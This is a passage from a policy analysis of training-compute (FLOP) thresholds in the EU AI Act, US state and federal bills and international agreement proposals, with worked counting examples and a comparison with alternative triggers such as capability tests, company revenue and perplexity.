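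2 × 28 × 4,096 × 2,048 ≈ 4.7 × 10^8 FLOPs,

while 2N is 1.2 × 10^9. Attention adds 39%, which raises the estimate for the whole run from 1.3 × 10^23 to about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOPs. The Commission's own worked example is therefore outside its 30% margin, even though the model passes the printed test by a factor of more than a million. The 39% would be lower if Alibaba stopped tokens from attending to other documents in the same sequence, as Meta did for Llama 3.

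The correction doesn't change Model C's status, because both figures are above 10^23. The mistake matters most for narrow models and for training on long sequences throughout. Developers usually train large models on very long sequences only in a short final stage of pre-training. For DeepSeek-V3, the two long-context phases added 2.8% to the compute. Reinforcement learning with long chains of reasoning could add more, and a provider relying on footnote 13 would have no warning that 6ND had become a poor estimate.

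The footnote has two smaller problems. It points to footnote 16 for its source, but the reference to Kaplan and colleagues is in footnote 14. It also describes 6PD as "non-embedding compute", although the annex defines P as the total number of parameters. This difference can also matter in small models, where embeddings are a large share of the total.

### The debate over raising 10^25

The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It can do this through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation that doesn't have to go through the full legislative process.

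Pressure to revise the threshold began before the duties applied. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a way to rebut the classification. The Commission planned to brief member states that September.

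In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which describes an internal note. The Commission gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. By April, it still hadn't committed to a change. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the following months.

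Faster chips have shortened the time needed to reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 of NVIDIA's A100 chips need about 93 days to perform that many operations, while 10,000 B200s need about 13. Raising the threshold tenfold would remove the presumption of systemic risk for models such as Llama 3 405B, although the Commission could still designate them individually.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text that Eduverse reproduces still has the 10^25 threshold. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) doesn't list the threshold among the topics for the 18 November meeting of the AI Board, where member states discuss the Act. In early December 2026, there was still no sign of a decision.

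Uuk also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who want the EU to be able to check what providers report, including their compute use. The strictest duties currently depend on providers' own declarations, and they still would if the threshold were raised.

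## Compute thresholds in the United States and in international proposals

Most American laws and bills that regulate AI models by training compute use a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Llama 3 405B, trained with roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOPs, is above the European threshold but below the American one. The American definitions are a sentence or two long and lack detailed counting instructions like those in the EU's annex.

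### From an executive order to state law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Companies also had to report computing clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days. The Secretary of Commerce could replace these interim thresholds.

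President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but legislators kept using its numbers. The U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bill that never became law, includes both the 10^26 threshold and the cluster speed threshold. Most later texts also kept the phrase "integer or floating-point". This closes a possible gap, because a threshold in FLOPs alone wouldn't cover arithmetic done in low-precision integer formats.

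California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties, such as publishing a safety framework. Only the legislature can change the threshold, but a state department must recommend updates every year from 2027.

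New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 further required that the training compute cost more than $100 million. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul then brought the act's definitions close to California's. According to Tam's *United States*, a law-firm overview, the act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

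The Illinois law, SB 315, very likely has the same compute threshold. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three state laws with a federal draft that uses 10^26. The main differences it identifies are in revenue, safety incidents and penalties rather than compute.

Utah nearly joined them. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes HB 286, which combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a $500 million revenue test for the heaviest duties. The bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House opposed it.

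South Korea also uses a FLOP threshold. A decree under its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets 10^26 FLOPs of cumulative training compute as one of the conditions for safety duties.

### The federal bills

No federal law had replaced the executive order's threshold by early December 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June. The draft set a threshold of 10^26 operations, and *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that this included fine-tuning. Developers also needed more than $50 million in annual revenue to be covered, and more than $500 million to be subject to the main duties.

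The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The safety provisions went into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July. It has three tiers, and each adds to the duties of the one below:

| Tier | Compute | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
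|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | over 10^26 | no minimum | no minimum | transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large | over 10^26 | over $50 million | at least $1 billion | safety framework, annual audit, registration |
| Very large | over 10^26 | over $5 billion | at least $10 billion | continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, another LessWrong post, welcomes the removal of the revenue minimum from the lowest tier. Under the June draft, a well-funded laboratory with no products could have trained frontier models without duties. The fix is partial because the two upper tiers require both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that spent $10 billion and earned nothing would stay in the lowest tier.

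The next table compares the FRONTIER Act with the texts above and with an earlier Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the Senate bill.

| Text | Status | Number | Compute counted | Counting method | Second condition | Who may change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | revoked | 10^26 (10^23 for biological data) | training; later stages not mentioned | none | none | Secretary of Commerce |
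| California, SB 53 | law | 10^26 | first run and later training | none | revenue, for heavier duties | state legislature |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | not law | 10^26 | total training compute | none | none | Secretary of Energy proposes, Congress approves |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | not law | 10^26 | first run and later training | none | revenue and spending, for heavier duties | an Under Secretary of Commerce, upwards only |

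As the last cell for the FRONTIER Act shows, the bill only allows the threshold to be raised, even though the Under Secretary has to choose the threshold that best captures models with catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but that would take an act of Congress.

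The bill also has some drafting slips. Its text gives the threshold as "10✖26", which would be 260 operations if read as multiplication. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan confirms that the threshold is 10^26. The definition of a frontier developer and the power to raise the threshold both refer to "subsection (l)" of a section that has only numbered paragraphs. The threshold is in the twelfth paragraph, and l is the twelfth letter, so a court would probably have little trouble identifying the intended paragraph.

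Trahan has since reworked the bill. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that her 19 November outline would preserve stricter state laws that the original would have displaced, and that the full text was still unpublished ten days later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte hasn't signed on to the changes. If stricter state laws survive, developers may have to check the same model against several definitions.

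Two newer proposals compete with the FRONTIER Act. On 3 December, Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Three House members, including one Republican, have released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with the revised FRONTIER Act and gives no compute threshold for any of the three.

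The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require developers to set and keep to limits on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Training compute is an obvious candidate for such a limit. If the limits covered it, FLOP counts would cap how much training a developer may do, whereas the other bills use them only to determine which duties apply.

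Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, reportedly with a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) gives no compute threshold, but describes the framework behind the draft as limited to developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion. Since either condition suffices, this test would cover a laboratory with high spending and no revenue, which the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers would not. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in October it would revise the draft after safety advocates criticised it.

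Some bills avoid FLOP counts. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act defines frontier models by what they can do, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The AI Kill Switch Act uses two monetary tests. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) lists them as more than $100 million in training compute at US cloud prices and at least $500 million in revenue from the system in the previous year.

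A cost test can be converted into FLOPs by assuming a price for computing. At $2 per hour for an H100 chip, $100 million buys 50 million hours, which at 40% utilisation is about 7 × 10^25 FLOPs. At $3 per hour, it is 4.7 × 10^25. The equivalent FLOP threshold would rise whenever computing became cheaper, without an amendment to the law.

### What "operations" leaves open

A developer well above or below 10^26 doesn't need a precise counting method. For one close to the threshold, the choice of method can decide whether the law applies. Consider a hypothetical mixture-of-experts model with these features:

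- 300 billion active parameters out of 3 trillion in total
- 96 layers of width 16,384, all with ordinary attention
- 50 trillion training tokens, in sequences of 16,384
- reinforcement learning in which the model writes 2 trillion tokens, in sequences of the same length, and trains on half of them

The 6ND rule with active parameters gives

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 9.0 × 10^25 operations.

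The causal context term in training is 6Lnd, or 1.55 × 10^11 FLOPs per token, which adds 8.6%. Full counting doubles this. The table shows the total under different methods. All rows except the first and last include the context term, with causal counting unless labeled otherwise.

| What the developer counts | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| 6ND with active parameters | 9.0 × 10^25 | no |
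| Pre-training, causal counting | 9.8 × 10^25 | no |
| Pre-training, full counting | 1.05 × 10^26 | yes |
| Pre-training and the weight updates in reinforcement learning | 9.97 × 10^25 | no |
| The same, plus generating all 2 trillion tokens | 1.01 × 10^26 | yes |
| Pre-training, plus writing 5 trillion of its tokens with a model of the same shape | 1.01 × 10^26 | yes |
| Pre-training, with every forward pass repeated to save memory | 1.30 × 10^26 | yes |
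| Pre-training, with a multiply and an add as one operation | 4.9 × 10^25 | no |
| 6ND with total parameters | 9.0 × 10^26 | yes |

Using total parameters to calculate FLOPs is wrong for a mixture-of-experts model. A developer that stayed below the threshold by counting a multiply and an add as one operation would have a weak case, because chip makers count them as two.

The choice between causal and full counting is harder. The definitions refer to the computing power used for training, which suggests counting the operations the chips performed. That count depends on whether the attention software skips the masked query-key pairs, so two developers could train identical models and fall on different sides of the threshold. Repeated forward passes raise the same problem. The EU tells developers to leave them out, but the chips do perform those operations during training, and the American definitions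 don't exclude them.

Compute used for reinforcement learning clearly counts in California and under the FRONTIER Act. The texts don't mention generation separately, but reinforcement learning requires the model to generate its own attempts, so the better reading includes the compute used to generate them. On that reading, the hypothetical model exceeds the frontier model threshold by about 1%. It is less certain whether compute used to generate synthetic data for pre-training counts. The EU includes it unless the data is publicly accessible, while the American definitions refer only to the "original training run" and later changes to the model.

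Estimating compute from the hardware wouldn't settle such a close case. Meta's utilisation for Llama 3 ranged from 38% to 43%, and choosing one end of that range over the other changes an estimate by 13%. The American definitions have no margin of error, whereas the European Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so a reported figure of 9.8 × 10^25 would be acceptable for any of the first six rows of the table.

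The FRONTIER Act doesn't clearly make anyone responsible for filling these gaps. Its section on rulemaking covers safety frameworks, outside assessors, reporting procedures and the thresholds, but doesn't mention a counting method. The bill adds the compute used in the original training run to the compute used in any "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". The Under Secretary must set criteria for when a modification is "substantial", and those could affect the count. The summary from Trahan's office mentions only the original run and later substantial modifications, so small rounds of fine-tuning might not count.

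The same sentence is unclear about companies that build on someone else's model. Suppose a company fine-tunes an open-weight model whose original training took 1.1 × 10^26 operations. If the original training counts, the company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts fine-tuning. If only its own compute counts, it would have to perform 10^26 operations itself. The second reading is more practical, but the wording allows both. The EU's one-third rule covers this situation, but the FRONTIER Act's definitions contain no equivalent.

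### Thresholds in proposed international agreements

The proposals for international agreements are further apart than any of these counting methods. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing limits on AI development. Four of them, all from 2025, give compute thresholds:

- a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence
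- a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a global "pause button"
- *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues
- Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*

Governments haven't adopted any of these proposals. The next table separates the compute thresholds above which training would be banned from those above which it would need a licence or, in Scher and colleagues' proposal, monitoring.

| Proposal | Banned above | Licensed or monitored above |
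|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOPs, or 10^23 in post-training | 10^22 FLOPs, or 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOPs | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOPs, or 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOPs, or 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOPs, or 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOPs, or 10^18 FLOP/s |

The strictest proposal would have required monitoring of GPT-3's training in 2020 and made DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, which used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs, illegal. The two most permissive proposals would have required a licence for Llama 3 405B. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute is so close to 10^25 FLOPs that whether Al Ramiah's proposal would ban it could depend on the counting method.

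The speed limits restrict how quickly anyone could reach the limits on total compute. Under Aguirre's proposal, a computer running at either speed limit would take 116 days to perform the matching number of FLOPs. Under Miotti's, it would take a little over three years. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would reach Scher's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOPs in about 18 days and the ban threshold of 10^24 in five years.

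A lower threshold is harder to enforce because smaller computing facilities can exceed it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres with at least 10,000 H100s or their equivalent, which draw about 10 megawatts and have distinctive cooling equipment. With 1,000 chips, the cooling looks much like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single open-source analysis, which assumes that nobody is hiding the site.

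The following table shows how long facilities of these sizes would take to reach several of the thresholds, calculated at 40% utilisation:

| H100 chips | 10^22 FLOPs | 10^24 FLOPs | 10^25 FLOPs | 10^27 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 days | 293 days | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 293 days | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 2.9 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 293 days |

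A ban at 10^27 FLOPs would mostly affect sites that satellites can see. At 10^24, a single container of chips could reach the threshold within ten months, so enforcement would depend on tracking the chips themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten consider that feasible for new chips, because only a few companies make them and their key components. Existing chips are a bigger problem. Public data link 15.7 million of about 20 million AI chips to an owner, and they estimate that around a million would remain unaccounted for after further tracing. If those were all H100s in one place, they could reach even 10^27 FLOPs in about 29 days.

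Koopmanschap and Barten also expect that thresholds will have to fall over time, as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for dangerous capabilities. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could raise the American threshold but not lower it.

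## Whether a FLOP count is a good legal trigger

Every threshold in these laws and proposals is based on the assumption that training compute gives some indication of how dangerous a model could be. A finished model's FLOP count is fixed, but the relation between FLOP count and ability changes from year to year.

### The case for a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for using compute as a legal trigger. Large training runs are expensive, so developers plan them carefully and can estimate the total compute before they start. A regulator can then require precautions during training, such as protecting the model against theft. Cloud providers can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or its data. A developer that evades the threshold by using less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. Benchmark scores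 are easier to manipulate without making the model much less capable.

Training cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^26 FLOP run costs $70 million and a 10^25 FLOP run costs $7 million, assuming $1.80 per hour for an H100 chip. Those figures imply utilisation of about 72% of the chip's 16-bit peak, far above what Meta achieved with Llama 3. At 40% utilisation, the runs would cost about $126 million and $12.6 million, and a well-funded start-up could afford the smaller one.

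Heim and Koessler call compute only a crude proxy for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with abilities, and abilities with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. They therefore want a threshold to trigger notification, testing and risk assessment, and the results to determine most of the precautions. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks, whether or not anyone has shown that a particular platform is harmful.

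*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also rejects using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, which is how the proposed international bans use it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which sets out the "pause button" plan, defends this use by arguing that tests can't detect dangers nobody has thought to test for. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't make compute a more accurate measure of risk.

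### Small models that beat large ones

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed compute threshold to work. Her evidence includes small models that outperform much larger ones. Llama 3 8B easily beats Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters.

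These comparisons use parameter counts, which exaggerate the difference in compute. Llama 3 8B has 4.4% of Falcon's parameters, but its developer trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with Falcon's 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND estimate, Llama 3 8B used 7.2 × 10^23 FLOPs, or 19% of Falcon's 3.8 × 10^24. Falcon was still not the better model despite using about five times as much compute, so the comparison supports Hooker's point, but less strongly than the parameter counts suggest.

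Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, even though small models sometimes beat larger ones. The article dates from the GPT-4 era, and its claim is harder to check for later models. For example, Epoch AI gives no compute figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Hooker also objects that current harms occur far below the thresholds. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and leak more memorised data, but these effects appear well below 10^25 FLOPs. Heim and Koessler would handle such problems with rules that don't depend on compute, as the EU does with copyright. This answers the objection as long as those rules exist.

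They have a weaker answer to Hooker's complaint that no government has justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26, and they acknowledge high uncertainty about the risk at any given level of compute. Hooker would replace the fixed number with a percentile of the models released that year, and combine compute with other measures in a risk index. But nobody knows a year's distribution until the year is over, so a developer couldn't be sure before training whether its model would exceed the threshold. Using the previous year's distribution would fix that, but the threshold would always be a year out of date.

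### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

The table extends those rates over three years, roughly the time since Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 threshold. This is an extrapolation, because the data end in 2023.

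| Halving time | Reduction over three years | Compute that then matches an earlier 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 147-fold | 6.8 × 10^23 |
| 8 months | 23-fold | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 14 months | 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 |

GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 fit the middle row. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOPs, based on its hardware and training time. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months later and scored slightly higher on MMLU, an exam-style test, after pre-training with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs. That is 6.4 times less compute, or a halving about every eight months. A single pair is weak evidence, and MMLU covers only some of what models can do.

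Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency improves gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust the threshold. Deciding which way to move it is harder. The threshold should fall as algorithms improve if the law is meant to catch a particular dangerous ability, but rise with the leading developers' budgets if it is meant to cover those developers. Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute at about four times per year. After three years, a threshold of 10^25 would have to fall to 4.4 × 10^23 for the first purpose or rise to 6.4 × 10^26 for the second, a difference of more than a thousandfold.

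Heim and Koessler see reasons to raise a threshold over time and reasons to lower it. It might be raised because cheaper computing brings smaller companies above a fixed line, and because experience may show that models just above the line are fairly harmless. A reason to lower it is that society may be poorly prepared for an ability that has become cheap. The EU's duty to keep up with the state of the art suggests a rising threshold, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP with periodic reviews. Regular reviews are also proposed in the abstract of their study for the Commission, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025).

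### Distillation

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a student could become nearly as capable as its teacher while staying below 10^25 FLOPs.

The EU's count leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model. In the earlier example of a small model trained on text from Llama 3 405B, the count therefore covers only about 2% of the total compute behind the student.

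Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would put even a very weak student above the threshold whenever its teacher was. Fenwick points to another safeguard in the AI Act, which also lets the Commission classify models by benchmarks and other indicators. If the teacher is above the threshold, its developer already has duties.

This leaves students trained by another company, which may have access only to the teacher's answers and not know how much compute went into training the teacher. Anthropic (2026), in its Advanced AI Framework, proposes that large developers monitor for unauthorised distillation and have channels for reporting it to the government and to one another. Such reports could alert a regulator to a capable student whose own FLOP count falls below the threshold.

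### Computation at the time of use

A model can also become more capable after training if it writes longer chains of reasoning or makes many attempts at a problem. Suppose a model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters writes a 500-token answer. The parameter term is

2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × 500 = 3.7 × 10^13 FLOPs.

If it instead makes 100 attempts of 50,000 tokens each, it uses 3.7 × 10^17 FLOPs. That is 10,000 times as much compute on the problem, but only about a nine-millionth of what DeepSeek used for pre-training, and none of it counts as training compute.

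*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four ways to get around a training threshold, taken from work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute when the model runs. The EU's cumulative count largely covers the first three, because it includes the training of any weights the developer starts from, but it can't cover the fourth. Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training FLOPs might need only 10^24 if the model uses enough compute when it runs, but offers this as an illustration, not a measurement.

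Heim and Koessler report estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They would lower the threshold to allow for this. To catch models that such improvements could raise to the level of an unimproved 10^26 FLOP model, the threshold would have to be between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

They also recommend counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. That advice is outdated because reinforcement learning now takes a larger share of compute, and leaving it out would give developers a reason to shift more of their training to it. The EU and California both count reinforcement learning compute.

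Regulators could instead supervise how companies run their models. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari assesses 20 ways of doing so and finds that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring training runs. Such supervision could complement a training threshold, but it isn't ready to replace one.

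### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOPs, which ends in mid-2025, has 33 entries. It counts a model and its fine-tuned versions as one entry. Only Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, and Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, have estimates above 10^26. Epoch AI couldn't tell whether another 22 models are above 10^25.

Only forecasts are available for later dates. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of "notable" models, which include highly cited and record-setting ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) uses a separate projection.

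| Date | Kind of figure | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Epoch AI's list | 33 | 2 |
| Start of 2027 | Epoch AI's forecast | | about 30 (10 to 80) |
| End of 2028 | forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 |
| 2030 | Epoch AI's forecast | | 235 (61 to 528) |

The ranges in the Epoch AI rows come from its conservative and aggressive scenarios. If the central forecasts are right, about as many models will be above 10^26 at the start of 2027 as were above 10^25 in mid-2025.

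Neither threshold marks the frontier for long. The compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold each year, or tenfold in about 20 months. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2025) described 10^25 FLOPs as at the frontier and 10^26 as above it, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 had passed 10^26 a month earlier.

However, a first filter doesn't have to mark the frontier. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, about ten times as many as were above 10^25, so the higher threshold still excluded most of them. As more models pass the higher threshold, regulators' workload grows, because they would have to review 165 models instead of 33.

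### The Sacks objection

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's proposal on 30 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, the threshold is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOPs associated with leading models. Sacks argued that the rules would therefore reach smaller companies and independent developers, which are less able than large laboratories to absorb compliance costs.

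The factor of 100 is plausible. Grok-3's training compute was already 46 times 10^25 FLOPs in early 2025, and the largest training runs have probably grown since. But Anthropic's framework covers only developers that also have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, so it excludes small companies.

The company test excludes far more developers than the FLOP threshold does. With the assumptions above, a 10^25 run costs about $12.6 million, so a company could train 79 such models before spending $1 billion. In August, Fortune (2026) reported a similar defence from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said that many of the rules Anthropic had favoured exempted developers with low revenue or low training costs. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in start-ups, also favours revenue thresholds as a way to protect such companies.

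Sacks's objection therefore applies better to the EU's rule, which sets no minimum for company revenue or spending, than to the proposal he was criticising. Raising Anthropic's threshold to 10^26 would change little for small companies, because the company test already exempts them.

The company test has its own gap, since an efficient laboratory can build a capable model cheaply. At $2 per chip-hour, DeepSeek-V3's pre-training would have cost about $5.3 million. A laboratory this efficient could train a model well above 10^25 FLOPs and remain exempt. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem in its framework, which says that dangerous models may need less compute over time and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

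### Other triggers

Capability tests are a closer measure of risk than compute is. A regulator could test whether a model helps a novice plan a biological attack. But developers can't run such a test before the model exists, and a good result doesn't rule out dangers it wasn't designed to find. Heim and Koessler therefore put capability tests second, after compute has identified the models worth testing. The draft bill that followed Anthropic's framework has a similar structure. As Baker Botts describes it, the government could ask a court to halt a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

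In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large AI companies instead of individual models, much as American law regulates banks and insurers. They point out that AI products increasingly combine several models with other software, and that some of the risk comes from the combination. Three models trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOPs each would be below the EU's threshold, even if a company ran them as one system. A rule for the whole company would cover that system but, like the spending test, would not cover small laboratories with capable models.

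"Effective compute" is meant to account for better algorithms by multiplying a model's FLOPs by a measure of the algorithms' efficiency, but that measure is hard to agree on. The confidence interval from Ho and colleagues puts the efficiency gain over three years between 6-fold and 147-fold, so two reasonable estimates of a model's effective compute could differ 25-fold.

In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It equals e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. Unlike a FLOP count, perplexity reflects how well a developer used its compute. For example, Gopher and Chinchilla had similar training compute,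 but their predicted losses correspond to perplexities of 7.34 and 6.94.

Perplexity changes very little at large scale. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, raising compute a hundredfold from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOPs lowers the best achievable perplexity by 5%, from 6.76 to 6.41. Around 10^26 FLOPs, a 1% error in measuring perplexity would correspond to a two- to threefold difference in compute. These figures extrapolate the formula far beyond the data used to fit it, but they suggest that a legal limit on perplexity would need very precise measurement on an agreed set of texts.

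On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, first author on the 2020 scaling-law paper, published Anthropic's figures for the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. The last criticism is serious for any legal use, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A limit on perplexity would not restrict that kind of improvement.

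| Trigger | Available before training? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | yes, as an estimate | its relation to ability changes |
| Capability tests | no | they miss dangers nobody tests for |
| Company revenue or spending | yes | it misses small, efficient laboratories |
| Effective compute | yes, as a rough estimate | no agreed measure of efficiency |
| Perplexity | only as a prediction | it misses abilities gained in other ways |

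Training compute combined with a company test is the best of these options for a first filter. Both are available early, and the company test removes most of the burden on small developers. Regulators still need a way to include an unusually capable model from a small laboratory, such as the Commission's power to designate models below its threshold.

### How much counting errors matter

Hooker's remaining objection is that laws don't define FLOPs precisely enough, which leaves loopholes. The EU's annex closes many of these loopholes, but the American definitions leave most of them open. The table compares the size of these counting problems with the changes that affect what a threshold means.

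| Source of error or change | Factor |
|---|---|
| The Commission's 30% margin | 1.3 |
| Counting repeated forward passes | 1.33 |
| Counting a multiply and an add as one operation | 2 |
| Estimating compute from benchmark scores (Epoch AI's average error) | 2.2 |
| Improvements after pre-training | 5 to 20 |
| Better algorithms over three years | 6 to 147 |
| Growth of the largest training runs over three years | 64 |

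If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of 1.3 in about three months. Over three years, that decline would change which abilities a fixed threshold covers much more than a 30% error in counting FLOPs would.

Counting errors matter only for models near the threshold. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, 25 have numerical estimates, and six of those are between 1.0 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOPs. A 30% error could change whether the EU's threshold applies to those six. The next lowest estimate is 1.6 × 10^25, so the other 19 would stay above the threshold.

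None of the 25 estimates is within 30% of the American threshold of 10^26 FLOPs. The closest are GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI still can't say with confidence that Claude Opus 4 is above the threshold, because it puts the plausible range at 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Anthropic hasn't published the figures needed to narrow that range, and a more exact definition of a FLOP wouldn't supply them.
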